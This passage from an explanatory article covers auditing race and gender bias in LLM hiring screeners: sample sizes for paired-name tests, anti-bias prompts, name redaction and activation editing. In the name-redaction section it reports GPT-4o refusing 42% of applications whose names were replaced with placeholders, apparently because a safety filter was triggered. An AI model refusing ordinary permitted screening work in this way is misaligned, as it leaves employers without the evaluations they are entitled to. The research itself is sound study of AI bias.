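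The audit also has to be repeated whenever the model or the prompt changes. In Gao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names to favouring Black names in little more than a year. Changing one anti-bias instruction cut Mistral's gap from 15 points to 4. An annual audit of the kind Local Law 144 requires could be out of date within a week of publication if the model or prompt changes.

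### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect and on the share of discordant pairs. Write *δ* for the gap and *ψ* for the discordant share, both as fractions. For McNemar's test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, the auditor needs about

(1.96√*ψ* + 0.84√(*ψ* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

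pairs. For a gap of 3 points when 10% of pairs are discordant, *δ* is 0.03 and *ψ* is 0.10, and the answer is about 870.

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed, 10% discordant | Pairs needed, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |

An outcome audit needs far more data than a paired test to detect the same difference. If about 40% of applicants get an interview, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups takes roughly 4,200 real applicants in each group, and the auditor has to know each applicant's race. In a paired test, the auditor assigns the names and can reuse old résumés.

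Detecting a text effect takes more pairs than detecting a gap of the same size. If the results under the two prompts are unrelated and 10% of pairs are discordant, detecting a text effect of 3 points takes about 1,740 pairs. The auditor has to run each pair under both prompts, which comes to about 10,400 queries with the neutral version included. Detecting an effect of 1.5 points would take about 7,000 pairs.

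Testing the same résumés with both prompts can reduce the number of pairs an audit needs. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, that number falls by half. An auditor can estimate the correlation from a small trial run before deciding how many pairs to use in the full audit.

An employer that tests 20 positions at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average, even if none of them has a gap. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this but raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 3-point gap from 870 to about 1,650 per position. Randomness in the model's answers also raises the number needed, because it adds discordant pairs that have nothing to do with names. In preliminary tests, Gaebler and colleagues found that a model's rating of the same application varied by about half a point on the five-point scale.

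The pairs also have to come from enough different résumés. An auditor who tests each of 50 résumés with 18 pairs of names gets 900 pairs, but they contain much less information than pairs from 900 separate résumés would, because a résumé far from the cut-off will get the same answer with every name.

Many published experiments are small by this standard. Karvonen and Marks had 222 race pairs for each model and prompt. If 10% were discordant, that sample could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. They averaged over four instructions to increase precision, but those runs reused the same résumés.

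### Kitahara and Yamaguchi's four steps

The audit procedure that Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose starts from the job advertisement instead of the prompt. They recommend it for every advertisement before publication:

1. Count the words in the advertisement that belong to four lists (competitive, cooperative, inclusive and exclusionary) and flag any advertisement that one list dominates.
2. Give the advertisement to the production model with a balanced set of candidates from different groups, and collect its scores in both the recruiter and job-seeker roles.
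3. Turn the scores into selection rates at a realistic cut-off and apply the four-fifths rule.
4. Keep a record of the inputs, outputs, calculations and revisions, as the EU's AI Act will require.

The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals, and an employer could automate most of it. The word count is quick enough to run on thousands of advertisements, and the records would let someone check later what the employer knew and when.

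But the procedure, like their experiment, has no neutral advertisement for comparison, so it can't show whether the wording caused a gap. An employer that revised the advertisement after a warning might remove a harmless sentence and leave the preference in place. Adding a neutral version of each advertisement to the second step would fix this with little extra work.

The third step also reintroduces the weakness of the four-fifths rule, because the result depends on the cut-off score a company chooses. With inclusive advertisements, Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models gave Black candidates an average score of 8.45 and White candidates 7.16. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point, a cut-off of 8 would select roughly 83% of the Black candidates and 37% of the White ones, a ratio of 0.44, which falls well short of four-fifths. A cut-off of 6 would select nearly all of both groups,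 and the ratio of about 0.95 would easily pass.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that the four-fifths rule is an American rule of thumb and that European employers would need a different test. They note that their procedure checks how a model responds to an advertisement, not whether the advertisement is lawful. In the second step, an employer that screens applicants should use real résumés and its own screening question instead of the bare profiles and the recommendation question.

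### Auditing without access to the prompt

Journalists, regulators and rejected applicants usually can't see an employer's prompt, but they can measure the race or gender gap in the whole system's decisions by sending it invented applications, as researchers have done with human employers for decades. This shows how the employer treats applications with different names, which may be all an applicant cares about.

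Testing a live hiring process with fictitious résumés is slow and expensive. The auditor has to vary the résumés to avoid detection, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, and so loses much of the precision of a paired test. The auditor also sees only whether the applicant hears back, and a recruiter may have overruled the model or added a preference of their own.

An outsider can learn something from the model alone if it is publicly available. Castleman and colleagues designed their method for this situation, so it needs only job descriptions, not hiring records. The auditor could also add the employer's public careers page to the prompt, much as Karvonen and Marks did with Meta's. This would show what the model might do with such text, but not what the employer's system does, because the real prompt could omit the page or include instructions that change its effect.

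An auditor who doesn't have the prompt can't delete the text and run the applications again, so they can't measure the text effect. If the gap changes from month to month, they also can't tell whether the vendor updated the model or the employer rewrote its instructions. Published impact ratios don't help with either problem.

The pymetrics study suggests a way around this. At the researchers' request, the company evaluated 1,000 random applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for, and the researchers analysed the results. An employer or vendor could likewise run an auditor's pairs through the prompt with and without the diversity text and give the auditor only the answers.

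The auditor could then estimate the text effect without reading the prompt, but would have to trust that the company used the real prompt. Checks could help, such as running some of the applications through the live system and comparing the answers.

Few vendors are likely to volunteer their data. Pymetrics shared its data with Bommasani and colleagues under an agreement that gave it no right to edit or veto the research, and the researchers worry that their findings may discourage other companies from doing the same. They recommend that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access to data, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

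## Telling the model to be neutral, hiding names and editing its internal state

Deleting the diversity text from a hiring prompt may not remove a hidden preference, because the preference hardly changed when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's diversity section. Researchers have also tried telling the model to ignore race and gender, taking the name off the application, and editing the model's internal state to remove the race and gender signal. Instructions are the easiest to add but have been the least effective in tests. Editing has been the most effective, but it requires access to the model's internals.

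### Instructions that worked on short cases

Much of the reputation of anti-bias instructions comes from Tamkin and colleagues, who tested ten of them on Claude 2 in 2023. They measured preferences in log-odds, a scale on which a preference of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a favourable answer to 73%. Two instructions worked especially well. In one, they told the model that the law forbids considering protected traits. In the other, they said that the profile included those traits only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to imagine a version without them.

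Both left an average preference of about 0.15 across seven traits, including age, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The model's answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with its original ones, so it hadn't started giving everyone the same answer.

Tamkin and colleagues used a single paragraph about a person for each case, and they warned that longer documents such as résumés might change the results. Karvonen and Marks used résumés, and their average race gaps were all under 2 points when the prompt had no company text. But every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell from their results whether the instructions kept the gaps small. Gao and colleagues found similarly small gaps in most of the models they tested without any anti-bias instruction.

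### Four instructions with Meta's page

The table shows the race gap, in percentage points, under each of Karvonen and Marks's four instructions when the prompt included Meta's page. Every gap favours Black names.

| Model | Reminder that discrimination is illegal | Ban on favouring any group | Check for hidden assumptions | Statement of principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
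| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

No instruction works best in every model. The legal reminder has the smallest gap in GPT-4o but the largest in four other models. The ban on favouring any group, which Karvonen and Marks took from Tamkin and colleagues, has the lowest average gap, at 6.4 points compared with 7.0 to 8.5 for the others, but only because of Mistral. In the other six models, the ban averages 6.8 points and the check for hidden assumptions averages 5.7.

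Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Each figure comes from 216 to 240 pairs, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points if 10% of the pairs were discordant.

An instruction that works with one prompt may fail with another. When Gemma-2 27B was told to check for hidden assumptions, the gap was only 0.4 points with Meta's page in the prompt. With General Motors' text and a demand for the top 10% of candidates, the same instruction produced the largest gap of the four instructions, 8.6 points in favour of Black names. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to reason in writing and accept only the top 10%, its largest gap was 11.8 points in favour of Black names, and it occurred with the instruction not to favour any group.

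The instructions didn't eliminate the gaps in these results, though the gaps might have been larger without them.

Some wording may make the bias worse. The sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion that Gerszberg and colleagues tested as a remedy seems to have increased the preference for women in several models. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, also found failures in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They invented applicants for jobs and university places and gave them names typical of four racial groups. Without a fairness instruction, Gemma accepted 69.5% of White-named job applicants and 62% of Black-named ones.

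When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma not to discriminate, its answers to the same application varied with race more than twice as much as before. When they told it that affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision, it rejected everyone, which eliminated the gap but made the model useless for screening.

### Asking a model to forget what it has read

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) argue that a model may keep favouring a group after being told not to because, like a person, it is bad at working out what it would have decided without a piece of information.

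Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on 65 yes/no decisions adapted from Tamkin and colleagues' set, such as whether to promote someone. Eight versions of each decision stated the person's race and gender, and a ninth stated neither. The ninth version showed how each model answered when it really didn't have that information.

They tried telling the models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them. These instructions partly reduced the average preferences, although both models still favoured Black people under all three. But the answers moved further away from those the models gave without the information. In log-odds, GPT-4.1's answers were 3.9 away on average with no instruction, 4.6 when it had to ignore race and gender, and 9.2 when it had to answer as if it didn't know them. (A confident model can move several units on this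 scale without changing its yes or no, so the effect on actual decisions was probably less dramatic.)

Such instructions often made the models more likely to say yes to everybody, so an instruction could change who gets through for reasons unrelated to race or gender. An employer that measured only the gap between groups might miss this and count the instruction as a success.

Adding a redacted version of the case to the same conversation, after the models had already read the original, wasn't enough either. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.3 away from those it gave when the information was never included.

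When GPT-4.1 and Qwen were given an answer from a separate copy of themselves that had never received the original application, they mostly adopted that answer and no longer significantly favoured any group. When they could choose whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when they were simply told not to discriminate. A hiring system can skip this step by sending the model only a redacted application.

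### Removing the name

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese study from June 2026, compares giving the model an instruction with removing the candidate's name. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, then put each under 12 male and 12 female names whose final sound and final written character strongly signal gender. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager and nurse.

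Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. They estimate that this reduced the preference by only 0.02 points (the confidence interval runs from a 0.07-point reduction to a 0.02-point increase). All five models still favoured women, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no clear preference without the instruction.

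The prompt named a fictional employer but had no culture page, so an instruction can fail even in a fairly plain prompt. But the researchers tested only one wording, and the interval does not rule out a reduction of about two-fifths.

In another run, an automatic filter replaced every name with a placeholder. In the four models with usable results, this removed 0.135 points of the 0.139-point lead that women had when names were visible.

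The design more or less guaranteed this result, because the male and female versions of each application differed only in the name. With names hidden, the models received the same text twice, though they still gave the two copies different scores 17% of the time, even with randomness in their answers turned off. Average scores hardly changed, which is more informative because it suggests that hiding names didn't make the models stricter or more lenient.

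GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications that had a placeholder instead of a name, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. They suspect the placeholder clashed with the model's safety filter. A plain label such as "Candidate 12" might have avoided the problem, but an employer would need to test that before relying on it.

### Howard and Morehouse, Georgetown and Emory

Real résumés contain other signs of race and gender. Karvonen and Marks tested one of these, college affiliation, by adding a line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. Howard University in Washington and Morehouse College in Atlanta are historically Black. Georgetown and Emory are predominantly White universities in the same two cities, and the researchers considered all four broadly comparable in academic standing.

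With Meta's page in the prompt, all four open-weight models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, despite the anti-bias instructions. The average gap was 7.6 points in both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, 2.6 in Gemma-3 27B and 2.3 in Gemma-2 27B. In Mistral, one line about an alumni network produced a gap about two-thirds as large as the one names and pronouns had produced.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal more than race. The models might have responded to prestige or to what each college is known for teaching. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* also found preferences in anonymised résumés that kept only cultural hints, so hiding names evidently doesn't fully solve the problem.

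An employer could hide colleges too, but it would lose information that may be relevant to the job, and clubs, languages and volunteer work would remain. Hiding the name is still worth doing because it removes the most direct signal and works with any model, including one the employer can use only through a commercial service.

### How activation editing works

A language model represents each piece of text, called a *token*, as a list of thousands of numbers, which it revises at each layer. These numbers are its activations, or internal state. A trait such as race often corresponds to a *direction* in the space these numbers define. Activations from text about White people and text about Black people tend to lie at different positions along that direction.

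Karvonen and Marks moved every state to the same point along this direction. For race, the procedure at each layer is:

1. Run the model on short descriptions of people in White and Black versions, and average its states for each version. Call the two averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. Subtract *r*₂ from *r*₁. Divide each number in the result by that number's usual spread (its standard deviation), so that the most variable numbers don't dominate. Then scale the whole list to length 1. This is the direction, *u*.
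3. Find how far each average lies along *u* by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, which is written *r*₁·*u* and *r*₂·*u*. The midpoint is *b* = (*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*) / 2.
4. When the model screens a real applicant, replace every state *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the state's current position along the race direction, and *v*·*u* − *b* is its distance from the midpoint. The formula subtracts that distance along *u* and does not change the parts of the state at right angles to *u*.

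Suppose a state had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 6. A White-named applicant produces the state (5, 10), whose position along *u* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. That is 5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 5*u*, or (3, 4), and leaves (2, 6). The same application under a Black name produces (−1, 2), whose position is 1. The edit adds 5*u* and again leaves (2, 6), so the later layers receive the same state for both applications. In a real model, the two states would also differ in other ways, and the edit wouldn't remove those differences.

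Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, with its own direction and midpoint, and applied both shifts at every token and every layer. They first tried a simpler edit that set the position along *u* to zero instead of the midpoint. That worked in Mistral and Gemma-2 but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

### What the editing changed

The table gives results for the four open-weight models with Meta's page, averaged over the four instructions. Race gaps are in percentage points and favour Black names unless marked otherwise.

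| Model | Race gap, before and after | White-named accepted, before and after | Black-named accepted, before and after | Change in general test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, 0.6 (White names) | 33.9%, 33.2% | 45.5%, 32.7% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 48.3%, 66.9% | 58.6%, 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 81.2%, 86.5% | 85.1%, 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, 0.5 (White names) | 78.5%, 79.5% | 80.7%, 79.1% | −0.5 |

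Across all the realistic prompts, the average gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The largest was 2.4 points, down from 6.8, and it was Mistral's preference for women when the prompt included Meta's page. With General Motors' text and the demand for the top 10%, no model had an average race gap above 0.6 points.

Some gaps under single instructions are larger than the averages. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with the check for hidden assumptions and men by 3.2 points with the statement of principle, and these gaps nearly cancel out in the average. Chance could explain much of this, but an employer would use only one instruction and should test that one.

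The edit can also close a gap by lowering one group's acceptance rate or by raising both groups' rates. In Mistral, the acceptance rate for Black-named applications fell by almost 13 points, to about the level for White-named ones, which hardly changed. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose, and the White-named rate rose by almost 19 points. Karvonen and Marks say that changes in acceptance rates mainly reflect the correction of the bias. That fits Mistral, but raising the White-named rate to the old Black-named rate would have brought Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate to only about 59%, not 67%. The edit must have made that model accept more applicants for some other reason.

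Without company text, where there was little preference to remove, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

The test scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. A loss of 0.1 points is trivial, but a loss of 3.7 might not be. MMLU doesn't measure whether an edited model still recognises the better of two candidates, which matters more to an employer.

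Most employers can't use this remedy themselves, because it requires changing a model's internal numbers while it runs. That is possible with open-weight models, but not with GPT-4o or Claude through their ordinary commercial services. The developers of those models could do it, as could a vendor that runs an open-weight model. Karvonen and Marks also built directions for only two contrasts, Black versus White and male versus female. Correcting a preference based on age or disability would require a separate direction.

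### Does an edit still work when the prompt changes?

Karvonen and Marks built their directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short invented cases, but the edit also worked on real résumés in much longer prompts. On the college test, it reduced the race gaps to about 2 points or less. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B had a small preference for Georgetown and Emory.

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They looked for a part of the internal state, larger than a single direction, that could be copied from one applicant to another with the same effect on the answer as swapping their names. In Gemma 2B, this part had 500 of the state's 2,048 dimensions. At the best layer, copying it gave the same answer as changing the name about 85% of the time. They then replaced its contents with the average over all four racial groups, which reduced their measure of bias by 58% in university admissions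 and 38% in hiring.

The part they found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, by 63% in that test. Deleting a random part of the same size reduced it by 46%, so less of the reduction may be due to race than it seems. When they presented the applicant as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the same edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. The measure of bias also fell, mainly because the model rejected almost everyone. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edits didn't transfer usefully to any of the new settings.

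Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. They edited larger models, with roughly 12 to 27 billion parameters compared with Gemma 2B's 2 billion. They also edited every token at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. A single direction taken from averages may also depend less on one prompt format than 500 dimensions fitted to one task's answers. Nobody seems to have tried both methods on the same models, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Until someone does, an employer that edits its model should repeat the paired test whenever it changes the prompt.

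### Editing as a diagnosis

Editing the model's internal state can also help explain where a preference comes from. If giving every applicant the same value along the race direction removes a gap, the gap probably depended on the model's internal signal for race. If the gap remains, the model may be responding to something else, such as the length of a name or the reputation of a college.

Karvonen and Marks apply this argument to their college test. They built the race direction from a separate set of cases, so it contained no information about these alumni networks. The edit still removed most of the preference for Howard and Morehouse, which suggests that the models were treating the colleges as a sign of race.

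Karvonen and Marks's argument would be stronger if they had reported a comparison with a random direction, because Nguyen and Tan showed that deleting a random part of a model's state can also reduce bias. The small changes in acceptance rates without company text make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation for Karvonen and Marks's result, though less unlikely for Gemma-3 12B.

The same approach could test how diversity statements affect a model's hiring decisions. A researcher could measure a statement's effect in a normal model and again in an edited one. If the effect disappeared after editing, the statement would be acting through the model's signal for race or gender. If the effect remained, the statement might have changed something else about how the model judged applications.

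Predicting a preference before it appears would be even more useful, since a vendor can't test every prompt its customers might write. Karvonen and Marks made an exploratory attempt at this using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. They estimated how strongly each feature pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no" in simple prompts, where the models looked unbiased.

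Models seemed to show larger gaps later, in the realistic prompts, if more of their influential features concerned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and could have found a pattern by chance among the many ways to run the analysis. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.
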